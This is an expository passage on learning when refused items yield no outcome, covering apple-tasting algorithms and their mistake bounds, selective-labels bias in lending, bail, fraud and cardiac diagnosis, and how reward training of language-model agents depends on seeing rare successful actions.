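| **Visible mistake** | Tasting a good apple | Eating a bad mushroom |
| **Hidden mistake** | Selling a rotten apple | Leaving a good mushroom |

The learner starts with a class of rules for predicting which items are good. In the realizable case, one rule in the class is right about every item, though the learner does not know which. In the agnostic case, every rule may be wrong about some items, for example because outcomes are noisy. Regret here is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number the best rule makes. A class is learnable if the regret per item tends to zero as T grows.

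### Tasting some of the refused items

Helmbold and his colleagues showed how to turn an ordinary learner, designed for full feedback, into an apple taster. Suppose that in the realizable case the ordinary learner makes at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives. The apple taster eats everything the ordinary learner would eat. When the ordinary learner would refuse an item, the apple taster eats it with a small probability p.

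The apple taster passes only the items it eats, with their labels, to the ordinary learner. The ordinary learner therefore receives a shorter sequence in which every item is labelled, so the limits on its mistakes still hold.

To choose p, we have to balance two costs. The apple taster eats at most pT of the items that the ordinary learner would refuse, and each of these tastes is wasted if the item is bad. But when the ordinary learner wrongly refuses good items, the apple taster misses 1/p − 1 of them on average before it tastes one and discovers the mistake. It can make at most M₋ such discoveries. If we round 1/p − 1 up to 1/p, the two costs together are at most

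pT + M₋/p.

With T = 10,000 and M₋ = 1, this gives:

| Chance of tasting a refused item | Wasted tastes | Missed good items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at p = √(M₋/T). Each cost is then √(TM₋), so the apple taster makes at most

M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

mistakes on average. Four times as many items lead to only about twice as many mistakes.

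This choice of p requires the learner to know T in advance. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes STAP, a version that does not need T. When STAP would otherwise refuse an apple, it tastes it with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of apples tasted so far. After 100 tastes, this probability is 10% if the learner has made no mistakes and 20% if it has made three.

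Brantley and colleagues used STAP to reduce the work of an expert who labels words in a text. A program suggests a label, and a classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with it. If the system consulted the expert only when the classifier predicted disagreement, it would never detect the disagreements that the classifier missed, so STAP makes it consult the expert in some of the other cases too. In three labelling tasks with a simulated expert, the system needed far fewer expert labels than a standard method, with similar or better accuracy.

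### Three rates of growth

For some classes of rules, no learner can avoid making about as many mistakes as the square root of the number of items. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of mushroom, and exactly one kind is good. With full feedback, a learner can refuse everything until it sees a good mushroom, so it makes only one mistake. With selective feedback, it has to try the kinds one by one. If the adversary shows it 100 kinds, 100 times each, for a total of 10,000 mushrooms, the learner may eat up to 99 bad ones before it finds the good kind. If it never tries the good kind, it misses 100 good mushrooms.

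If we reverse the labels so that exactly one kind is bad, the learner can eat everything until it finds the bad kind, making only one mistake.

Raman and colleagues introduced a measure called the effective width, W, that separates these cases. W is 1 if the class of rules limits the length of sequences in which the items could all be bad, but any item could also be the first good one. The learner can then eat every item that might still be good. It never refuses a good item, and its number of mistakes is at most the length of the longest such sequence.

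If there is no such limit, the adversary can keep showing items that might be good, and the learner would make too many mistakes by trying them all. The general definition lets the adversary choose each item in a sequence after seeing the earlier labels, as long as every possible labelling fits some rule in the class. The sequence ends at the w-th good item. W is the smallest w for which the class limits the length of these sequences.

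In the realizable case, the best learner's mistakes grow in one of three ways:

| What the learner knows | W | Full feedback | Selective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one kind is bad | 1 | 1 mistake | 1 mistake |
| Exactly one kind is good | 2 | 1 mistake | Grows as √T |
| Mushrooms above some unknown size are good | Infinite | T/2 mistakes | T/2 mistakes |

In the last example, the adversary always shows a mushroom whose size is halfway between the largest known bad one and the smallest known good one. Earlier results don't determine whether it is bad, so the learner can only guess, even with full feedback. Raman and colleagues point out that full feedback allows only the constant and linear rates in the realizable case. The square-root rate is therefore due entirely to selective feedback.

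A constant number of mistakes can still be large. Any finite class has W = 1, because each mistake eliminates at least one rule. Suppose a forager measures mushrooms to the nearest of 1,000 sizes and eats every mushroom that might be good. If the adversary starts with the smallest, the forager could make 1,000 mistakes. Over 10,000 mushrooms, random tasting guarantees at most 609 mistakes on average. Eating everything that might be good has the better guarantee only after about 27,000 mushrooms.

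### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, an older measure called the Littlestone dimension, L, is enough. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) with full feedback and a perfect rule in the class. L is 1 both when exactly one kind is good and when exactly one kind is bad, so it cannot explain why the first problem is so much harder under selective feedback. But Raman and colleagues prove that, when no rule need be perfect, the regret of the best learner lies between

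√(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T).

With L = 1 and T = 10,000, these limits are 35 and about 910, but both grow at almost the same rate. The best possible regret with full feedback also grows as √(LT), because noise causes many mistakes even when the learner sees every outcome. Selective feedback therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by at most a constant times √(ln T).

Only a learner that keeps exploring can achieve this. Suppose items are good 60% of the time, and an unlucky eater permanently stops eating them, as many did in the earlier calculations. Over 10,000 items, that eater makes about 2,000 more mistakes than one who always eats.

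Raman and colleagues achieve their upper limit with an algorithm called EXP4.AT, which gives each rule a weight and eats with probability

(1 − η) × (share of the weight on rules that call the item good) + η.

The last term is a minimum tasting rate. When the algorithm eats, it divides the observed loss by the probability it had of eating. A meal that had a 1% chance therefore counts 100 times, which on average makes up for the 99 similar items the algorithm refused. The algorithm then reduces the weight of the rules that were wrong.

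For N rules, the regret is at most 3√(T ln N). If the only rules are "always eat" and "always refuse", this limit is about 250 over 10,000 items, far less than the unlucky eater's 2,000. The algorithm needs a minimum tasting rate of only about 0.6%. For an unlimited class, Raman and colleagues replace the rules with at most Tᴸ stand-ins, which adds the extra ln T to the upper limit. They leave open whether a better algorithm could remove it.

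### Learning without random choices

The guarantees for random tasting hold only on average. A learner that tastes one in a hundred of the items it would otherwise refuse has a 5% chance of refusing a good kind at least 300 times before first tasting it.

When exactly one kind is good, a learner can avoid this risk by refusing each kind √T times before tasting it. With T = 10,000 items, at most 100 kinds can be refused 100 times each, so the learner tastes at most 100 bad mushrooms. It also refuses at most 100 good ones, so it makes at most 200 mistakes, however unlucky it is.

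This simple rule relies on there being only one good kind. Raman and colleagues conjectured that deterministic learners, which make no random choices, could also succeed in more complicated problems. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved that, in the realizable case, a deterministic learner can learn every class that a randomised one can. It makes at most a constant times √(LT log T) mistakes, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better. A randomised learner makes at most 3√(LT) mistakes on average. For those classes, avoiding random choices multiplies the mistakes by a factor that grows very slowly, as √(log T).

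In the agnostic case, an adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong in all T rounds, even one with full feedback. The adversary predicts each choice, then makes the item bad if the learner will eat it and good if the learner will refuse it. At least one of the rules "always eat" and "always refuse" is wrong in at most half the rounds, so the learner's regret against the better rule is at least T/2.

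### Choosing which item to try next

A forager in a wood full of mushrooms can often choose which one to examine next. Similarly, the learner in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* sees all n items at the start and picks their order, but it still learns an item's label only by eating it. The paper compares this to a company that reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview.

A learner that can choose the order makes at most one mistake on the size problem instead of n/2. It eats the largest mushroom first and works downwards, and when it finds a bad one, it refuses everything smaller.

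The freedom helps much less when at most one kind is good. Suppose there are 100 mushrooms of each of 100 kinds. The adversary makes one random kind good with probability 200/301, or about two thirds, and otherwise makes them all bad. A learner that refuses everything averages 66 mistakes, because it misses 100 good mushrooms about two thirds of the time. A learner that tries the kinds one by one until it finds the good one also averages 66. If it gives up after 50 bad kinds, it averages 75. No strategy averages fewer than 66, because every kind is equally likely to be the good one and the order in which the learner tries them makes no difference.

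In the realizable case, the number of mistakes now has four possible rates. It can stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow as n. It grows at least as fast as √n if there are arbitrarily large sets of items that might all be bad or might contain exactly one good item, which could be any of them. The size problem has no such sets, because if one mushroom is good then every larger one is too.

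The researchers had expected only three rates. They report that the language model GPT 5.6 Pro directed them to an older mathematical construction that led to the fourth. In their example of the fourth rate, mistakes grow at least as fast as log log n, but the researchers do not know exactly how fast.

The paper's algorithm for the √n case first sets aside every rule that classifies only a few of the remaining items as good. If one of these rules is right, the learner can refuse all the remaining items and miss only those few good ones. The learner then eats the item that the largest number of the other rules classify as good. If that item is bad, the learner can discard every rule that classified it as good. The algorithm repeats these steps until every rule has been set aside or discarded, then refuses the remaining items.

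So far, the adversary could decide each label during the game. If it has to fix all the labels in advance, the learner can use a random sample. For simple classes, such as the one with a single good kind, the learner eats 100 of 10,000 mushrooms at random and uses the results to predict the labels of the rest. The best-known prediction method has at most a 1% chance of being wrong about each remaining mushroom, so the learner makes at most 199 mistakes on average, up to 100 in the sample and 99 on the rest. The same approach works for any class that is learnable in this setting, though more complicated classes need a larger sample.

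### What the mistake limits leave out

These limits count every mistake equally. In the mushroom game from the previous section, wrongly refusing a good mushroom costs 5 and eating a poisonous one can cost 35. If every poisonous meal costs 35, the cost of random tasting is at most

35pT + 5M₋/p.

With T = 10,000 and M₋ = 1, the best tasting rate falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and the maximum loss falls from 4,000 to about 2,650. The loss still grows as a square root, but the lower tasting rate means missing more good mushrooms. This calculation does not apply to mushrooms that can kill.

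Grant and Leslie include unequal losses from the start, and allow a test to incur a loss even when testing is the right choice. Suppose a rotten apple that reaches the market incurs a loss of 10 and tasting any apple incurs a loss of 1. Tasting is then worthwhile if the apple has more than a 10% chance of being rotten, even without counting the value of the information gained.

They also replace the adversary's labels with random ones. A logistic function, which is a smooth curve, turns a weighted sum of an apple's features into its chance of being rotten. They prove that the average regret of Thompson sampling, the exploration method described earlier, grows at most as √(dT log T), where d is the number of features. The limit for the original conversion methods grows with the number of different possible items, so it is useless if there are infinitely many. The limit for an earlier method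 based on confidence bounds grows as d². With 22 features instead of one, that limit is 484 times as large, whereas the limit for Thompson sampling is less than five times as large.

Grant and Leslie's result is an average over many possible logistic functions, weighted by how likely the learner considers each one at the start. If those initial beliefs are badly wrong, the result is weaker than a guarantee that holds for every sequence. In their simulations, Thompson sampling and a related method still did better than the alternatives. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* continues this work with two more methods. One measures its uncertainty explicitly, and the other can use any algorithm that predicts outcomes from features as they arrive.

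Even with random labels, these models assume that the learner sees the outcome as soon as it eats and knows which item caused that outcome. If a delay leads the learner to blame the wrong item, as the forager blamed the blue berries, it may discard the correct rule. The guarantees for the realizable case all depend on keeping that rule.

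## Loans, bail, fraud and diagnosis when refused cases have no outcome

The apple-tasting guarantees apply to a learner that controls how often it tastes the items it would otherwise refuse. But a bank or a court usually starts with years of records that reflect other people's decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for such records, in which only the accepted cases have outcomes. Its main example is bail.

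A lender learns about repayment only by lending, and a doctor often needs a test to confirm a diagnosis. An insurer finds out whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it, so it doesn't learn about the frauds it pays without checking. Bail is more complicated because the judge also decides whether to set bail and how much, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. The records therefore show what defendants did under the conditions they got, not what they would have done under others.

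### Why accepted cases mislead

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a bank, half with a steady income and half with an irregular one.

| Income | Applicants | Accepted | Accepted and repaid | Refused | Refused but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
| Irregular | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 800 | 560 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 1,000 | 740 |

The bank cannot see the last column. In its records, 86% of borrowers repay, but the true rate among all applicants is 80%. The error is larger when the bank uses these records to test a model. Suppose a model predicts repayment for everyone the loan officers accepted and default for everyone they refused. Its predictions are correct for 86% of accepted applicants but only 56% of all applicants, because most of the people refused would have repaid.

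Retraining on accepted cases can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves this with an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature x = −1 and the rest have x = +1. The model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

1/(1 + e^(−θx)),

and the bank lends if this is at least 50%. Training can set θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum. With outcomes for everyone, the best setting is 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance and a loan. But if θ starts above 0, the bank lends only to people with x = +1. They all repay, so each round of training raises θ until it reaches the maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives its borrowers a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%.

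The model is deliberately crude, since no setting of θ lets it predict that everyone will repay. But the example shows that a lender can wrongly refuse most applicants without ever making a bad loan, whereas the hot stove effect begins with bad luck.

Even a steady supply of outcomes may not help if they all come from similar cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious type of claim. Each claim has two features, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and its chance of fraud increases with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, but the insurer starts with guesses of 2 and 1. The claims it investigates all have both features equal to 1, so it can learn that the weights sum to 2, but not whether they are 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5.

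In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the insurer's estimates settled on wrong values. When it instead picked claims at random, favouring those it estimated were more likely to be fraudulent, it learned the correct weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this method always works, and their insurer already knew the correct form of the equation.

Measures of fairness can fail in the same way. One common measure, equality of opportunity, compares groups by the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Among accepted applicants this share is always 100%, so the measured gap between groups is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, simulated a lender using three algorithms that were designed to keep the gap small but measured it only among accepted applicants. The true gaps were between 30 and 41 percentage points.

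### What the decision-maker saw and the records omit

If the loan officers in the example decided only from the income on the form, the 200 accepted applicants with irregular incomes are a fair sample of all 1,000, so the bank can correct its estimates. But officers may notice things that the form leaves out. Suppose half of the people with irregular incomes mention a signed contract for future work. Of these, 90% would repay, compared with 50% of the others, and the officers lend only to people with contracts. The records then show that people with irregular incomes repay 90% of the time. If the bank replaced its officers with a model trained on these records, the model would lend to everyone in this group, and only 70% would repay. Adding records of more loans by the same officers would make the model more confident in the 90% estimate without correcting it.

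Unrecorded information can even reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some dangerous conditions may leave the ECG normal. A doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal ECG usually has another reason, such as worrying symptoms, so tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually likely to be ill.

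The testing rates in their simulation show how strong this effect can be. Doctors in the simulation test 90% of patients with other warning signs. Without such signs, they test 90% of patients with the most abnormal ECGs but only 5% of those with the most normal. Warning signs appear in 90% of patients with ECG-invisible disease and 10% of the others. Suppose 10% of all patients have the invisible disease. Among the rest, 35% with the most abnormal ECGs and 5% with the most normal have a visible disease. The share of patients who are ill is then:

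| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| **Not tested** | 7.2% | 41.5% |

A model that learned perfectly from the tested patients would rate a normal ECG as slightly more dangerous than an abnormal one, even though the abnormal ECG is almost six times as dangerous among untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in hospital data. They trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict which of them would have an artery reopened or bypassed. Given one patient who did and one who did not, the models ranked the right one higher 74% to 77% of the time. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, the models ranked a patient who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days above a patient with neither outcome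 only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The two groups had different outcomes to predict, which might explain some of the drop. But the researchers also compared models trained on particular diagnoses, using the same 30-day outcome for all. A model trained on heart attacks from a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, ranked untested patients correctly 71% of the time. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did so only 31% of the time. We would expect this if doctors' choices about which tests to order had biased the models.

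### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in these judges' release rates in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 10 fail to return to court. We take the 90 people the lenient judge released and remove the 20 that a model ranks as riskiest. We know the outcomes of all 70 who remain. If only 7 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

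Contraction requires no guesses about outcomes, so it works even if the judges relied on information missing from the records. But the lenient judge's ten refusals still stand, so the method tests the model as a second check on that judge and cannot be used to estimate what would happen if the model released more than 90 people.

Researchers can extrapolate to learn about defendants whom even lenient judges jail. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct from 14%, 16% and 18% of those they release, researchers can extend the straight line to estimate 20% for a judge who releases everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants in New York City. They attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates to the release decisions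 themselves rather than to differences in risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed related methods to study judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Many comparisons of this kind also assume that judges differ only in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail. In its example, each judge decides whether people are liable for negligence, and 600 of every 1,000 were negligent. One judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the careful ones liable, and another finds 330 and 180. The first judge looks stricter, with 590 findings of liability against 510, but is just more accurate.

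Suppose a finding of liability raises a careful person's chance of being negligent later from 10% to 20%, and has no effect on anyone else. The first judge wrongly finds 160 fewer careful people liable, so 16 fewer of them are negligent later. A researcher who compared the judges would see more liability followed by less negligence, and would wrongly conclude that liability makes people more careful.

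In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) study when differences between decision-makers are enough to calculate a model's true error rate, and when they only narrow its possible range. They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which means they assume that it affects who gets accepted but does not otherwise affect the outcome. A loan officer who helps borrowers keep up their payments would violate this assumption.

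### Filling in missing outcomes

A bank can also fill in the missing outcomes with guesses. The crudest guess is that every refused case is bad, or that every untested patient is healthy. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study the harm caused by assuming untested patients are healthy when doctors test some groups less often. If 20% of each of two groups is ill, but doctors test 80% of the ill people in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded illness rates will be 16% and 8%. A model trained on these data will underestimate the risk in the less-tested group. Chang and Wiens instead treat the missing diagnoses as unknown, and alternate between estimating them and refitting the model. On synthetic data and a sepsis detection task, this reduced bias between groups without reducing overall accuracy.

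*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, the model can treat their refusals as outcomes. This could avoid repeating dangerous tests, but it also preserves any mistake the experts share, much as recording refusals as evidence entrenched the simulated bean eaters' mistakes.

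Errors in guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid matter more for groups that the lender refuses more often. If a model underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among refused applicants, the estimated repayment rate will be 6 points too low for a group with a 60% refusal rate and 2 points too low for a group with a 20% refusal rate. Valdrighi and colleagues show that an algorithm trained to make groups look equal can use such errors to reduce the measured gap without reducing the true one.

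### Weighting by the chance of acceptance

Inverse-probability weighting counts an accepted case more heavily the less likely its acceptance was, as the apple-tasting algorithm EXP4.AT did with its meals. In the bank's records, each borrower with a steady income had an 80% chance of acceptance and counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. Each borrower with an irregular income had a 20% chance and counts as five. The estimated number of people who would repay is

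720/0.8 + 140/0.2 = 1,600,

or 80% of all applicants, which is correct.

This weighting works only if the officers decided from recorded features and every applicant had some chance of acceptance. If they accepted people with irregular incomes because of unrecorded contracts, the method counts each member of an unrepresentative group five times. In the heart simulation, the weights prevented the reversed ranking only when they included the other warning signs as well as the ECG, and a real hospital may not have recorded those signs.

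A fixed cut-off violates the other condition, because people below it have no chance of acceptance and weighting the accepted cases cannot account for them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* tested a method that combines weighting with predicted outcomes in a lending simulation with such a cut-off. The method became very inaccurate, probably for this reason. Adding data from earlier versions of the model did not noticeably help.

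### Lending to a few refused applicants at random

The bank can create the missing chance of acceptance by lending to some refused applicants at random. Suppose it lends to 2% of the 1,000 people it refused, and 15 of these 20 borrowers repay. The estimated repayment rate for the whole refused group is 75%, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25/20) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Since the bank chose these people at random, the estimate does not depend on what the officers noticed about them. Each of the 20 stands for 50 refused applicants, so the estimated rate for all 2,000 applicants is (860 + 750)/2,000 = 80.5%, with a standard error of about 5 points.

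A sample this small can reveal a large mistake. If the bank's model had predicted that only half of the refused applicants would repay, 15 or more repayments out of 20 would have had only about a 2% chance. But the sample may be too small to show whether the bank should lend to the rest. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 40, lending is profitable when more than 80% of borrowers repay. The 20 test loans lose 50 in total, but the repayment rate among the other refused applicants could still be above 80%. Halving the standard error would take 80 loans instead of 20.

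The bank can learn more from its test loans by choosing who receives them. In the example, the 200 refused applicants with steady incomes would repay 90% of the time, so lending to them would be profitable. If the bank made 20 test loans at random, only about four would go to this group. It could make more of its test loans to the group and still use weighting to estimate the rate for everyone, as long as it recorded each person's chance of selection.

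Valdrighi and colleagues built exploration into their lending algorithm, which favours policies that do not separate accepted and refused applicants too sharply. The algorithm reduced the true gap between groups to 3 percentage points, but the lender made less money. In the simulation, it started with 1,000 units of money and ended with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under an algorithm that pursued only profit. Part of this shortfall comes from treating the groups equally rather than from exploration.

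### Who bears the cost of a test

Accepting cases at random to learn their outcomes can harm people. A borrower who defaults on a test loan may end up with a worse credit record than if the bank had refused the loan. A defendant released at random may hurt someone who had no say in the experiment, and an invasive heart test can injure a healthy patient. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy for learning may be infeasible when the consequences are serious.

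But refusal also harms people, and the records do not show that harm. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the mistakes a lender can see mainly hurt the lender, while those it cannot see mainly hurt applicants. In the example, the bank knows about its 140 defaults but not about the 740 good borrowers it turned away. In Schubert and colleagues' hospital data, 12.7% of the untested emergency visits led to a major cardiac event within 30 days. Not all of these visits involved a missed diagnosis, but a hospital that counted only its test results would overlook all those that did.

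This reply shows that refusing everyone is not automatically safe, but it does not show that testing is worth the harm, because nobody has measured the harm done by refusing. The case for random acceptance is stronger when a mistake does little harm and the institution running the test bears it. An insurer that randomly checks a few ordinary claims loses some staff time and may annoy honest customers. A bank can keep its test loans small. For bail, differences between judges already provide some of the evidence, without anyone releasing a defendant at random.

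Tests can also leave out the riskiest cases. In one version of their algorithm, Valdrighi and colleagues refused everyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25% and randomised only the rest. In the lending simulation, the true gap between groups was still only 5 percentage points. But the lender learned nothing directly about the people it always refused, so its predictions about them could still be wrong.

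### When the data support only a range

Without a random sample or assumptions about the refused applicants, the bank can still calculate a range for the overall repayment rate. Of the 2,000 applicants, 860 repaid and 1,000 were refused and have no outcome. The rate is therefore between 43%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 93%, if all of them would have. More records of the same kind will not narrow this range.

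The same gap limits how well the bank can evaluate a new model. D'Amour had this problem while working for a company that made very small loans. He could check cases where the model was stricter than the loan officers, because those borrowers had a repayment record, but not cases where it was more lenient. Suppose a model would refuse 100 people whom the officers accepted, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. It would also accept 300 people whom the officers refused. In the first group, the model makes 60 mistakes and the officers made 40. In the second, the model could make anywhere from 300 fewer mistakes than the officers, if everyone would have repaid, to 300 more, if everyone would have defaulted. Overall, the model might make anywhere from 280 fewer mistakes than the officers to 320 more.

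A randomised trial can show whether a model's advice reduces loan officers' mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this, and D'Amour explains the proof. Suppose officers without advice lend to 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 430 repay. Officers with advice lend to 550 of another 1,000, and 475 repay. The officers with advice made 5 more bad loans. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would repay, so 45 more repaid loans mean about 45 fewer wrong refusals. The advice therefore prevented about 40 mistakes overall. The bank can work this out without knowing how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and officers never have to lend to someone they would refuse.

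A range can also be enough for a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that one can sometimes find an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups than the current one, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be misleading, which matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate.

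Further assumptions narrow the range. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* assumes that people with similar features have similar chances of repaying. If the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between features, and accepted applicants with certain features repay 60% of the time, refused applicants one unit away would repay between 45% and 75% of the time. In the paper's lending simulation, this assumption reduced the average range for refused applicants to about 8 points. A model trained against the worst case within these ranges came closer than the alternatives to one trained on every outcome. But when the lender uses a fixed cut-off, it cannot learn from accepted cases alone how quickly the chance of repayment changes. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this rate from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

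For some decisions, no later observation can supply the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody could know whether they would have regained consciousness. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death seems to confirm their prediction. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

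For each patient, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well sometimes gave very different probabilities for those with unknown outcomes. Training a model to agree with the experts usually made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates can show that two models disagree about the patients with unknown outcomes, but not which model is right.

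## How language models learn from the results of their own actions

The bank in the previous section retrained its model on loans it had approved earlier. A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or filling in a form, and it too can learn from the results of its own choices. There are two ways it can do this. During training, a developer can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that successful actions become more likely. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the agent can still learn by reading a record of what it has tried, either earlier in the same conversation or in notes saved from previous tasks. It loses what it learned this way if someone deletes the record.

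### Rewarding attempts that beat their group

In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and a program scores each one, for example with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. Training changes the weights in proportion to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(attempt i),

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the group's mean, and P is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. Attempts that did better than the group therefore become more likely, and attempts that did worse become less likely. Methods of this kind are called policy-gradient methods. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas the forager adjusted a value estimate.

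| Successes in a group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the weights do not change and the model does not learn to avoid what it just tried. The weights also do not change if all eight attempts succeed.

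A policy-gradient learner also learns slowly about anything it rarely does. Suppose a forager eats with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is a single adjustable preference, and suppose eating pays μ on average and refusing pays nothing. Its average reward is pμ, and the slope of that reward as h changes is

p(1 − p)μ.

For brown mushrooms (μ = 2), the slope is 0.5 when the forager eats half of them but only 0.02 when it eats one in a hundred. A forager that has almost stopped eating a good food therefore relearns to eat it about 25 times more slowly than one that eats it half the time. It still recovers if training lasts long enough, because p never reaches zero.

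### A key that may have jammed

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how this kind of training changes how readily a model gives up a familiar action. Their agent has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer has no effect. But one lock in twenty has changed, and only the hammer opens it. When the key fails, the agent sees the word "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed.

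After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π is above 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million written-out games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In the first experiments, the player in those games picked up the hammer with probability π(k), and the models learned to do the same. Further training with rewards for opening the chest then changed their choices:

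| Failures of the key | Chance that the lock has changed | Model chooses the hammer, before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Reward training made the model switch more decisively from the key to the hammer, even though most of its rewards came from using the key. It used the hammer less often after one failure, when the key was still the better bet, and more often after two. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

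This worked because the models already used the hammer fairly often. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then replaced most of the games with ones in which the player kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Most training runs still learned to switch when the remaining games showed the hammer in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in one of every 232 or less often. In those 90 runs, training even lowered the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

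In nearly every run, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool or for none of them. Of 210 runs, it learned none in 138, all nine in 53, and some in 19. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule about changing tools after failures.

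### Counting the groups that contain a success

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from one number, which they calculated before training. It is the number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer at the right time and win:

D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ].

Here N is the number of attempts in a group, qᵢ is the untrained model's chance of winning with the hammer in one attempt at problem i, and the sum runs over all groups. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, and nine in ten did with about 80.

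Suppose a rare action succeeds in 0.2% of attempts and the model makes its attempts in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.998⁸, or about 1.6%. Reaching 35 groups with at least one success then takes about 2,200 groups, or roughly 17,600 attempts.

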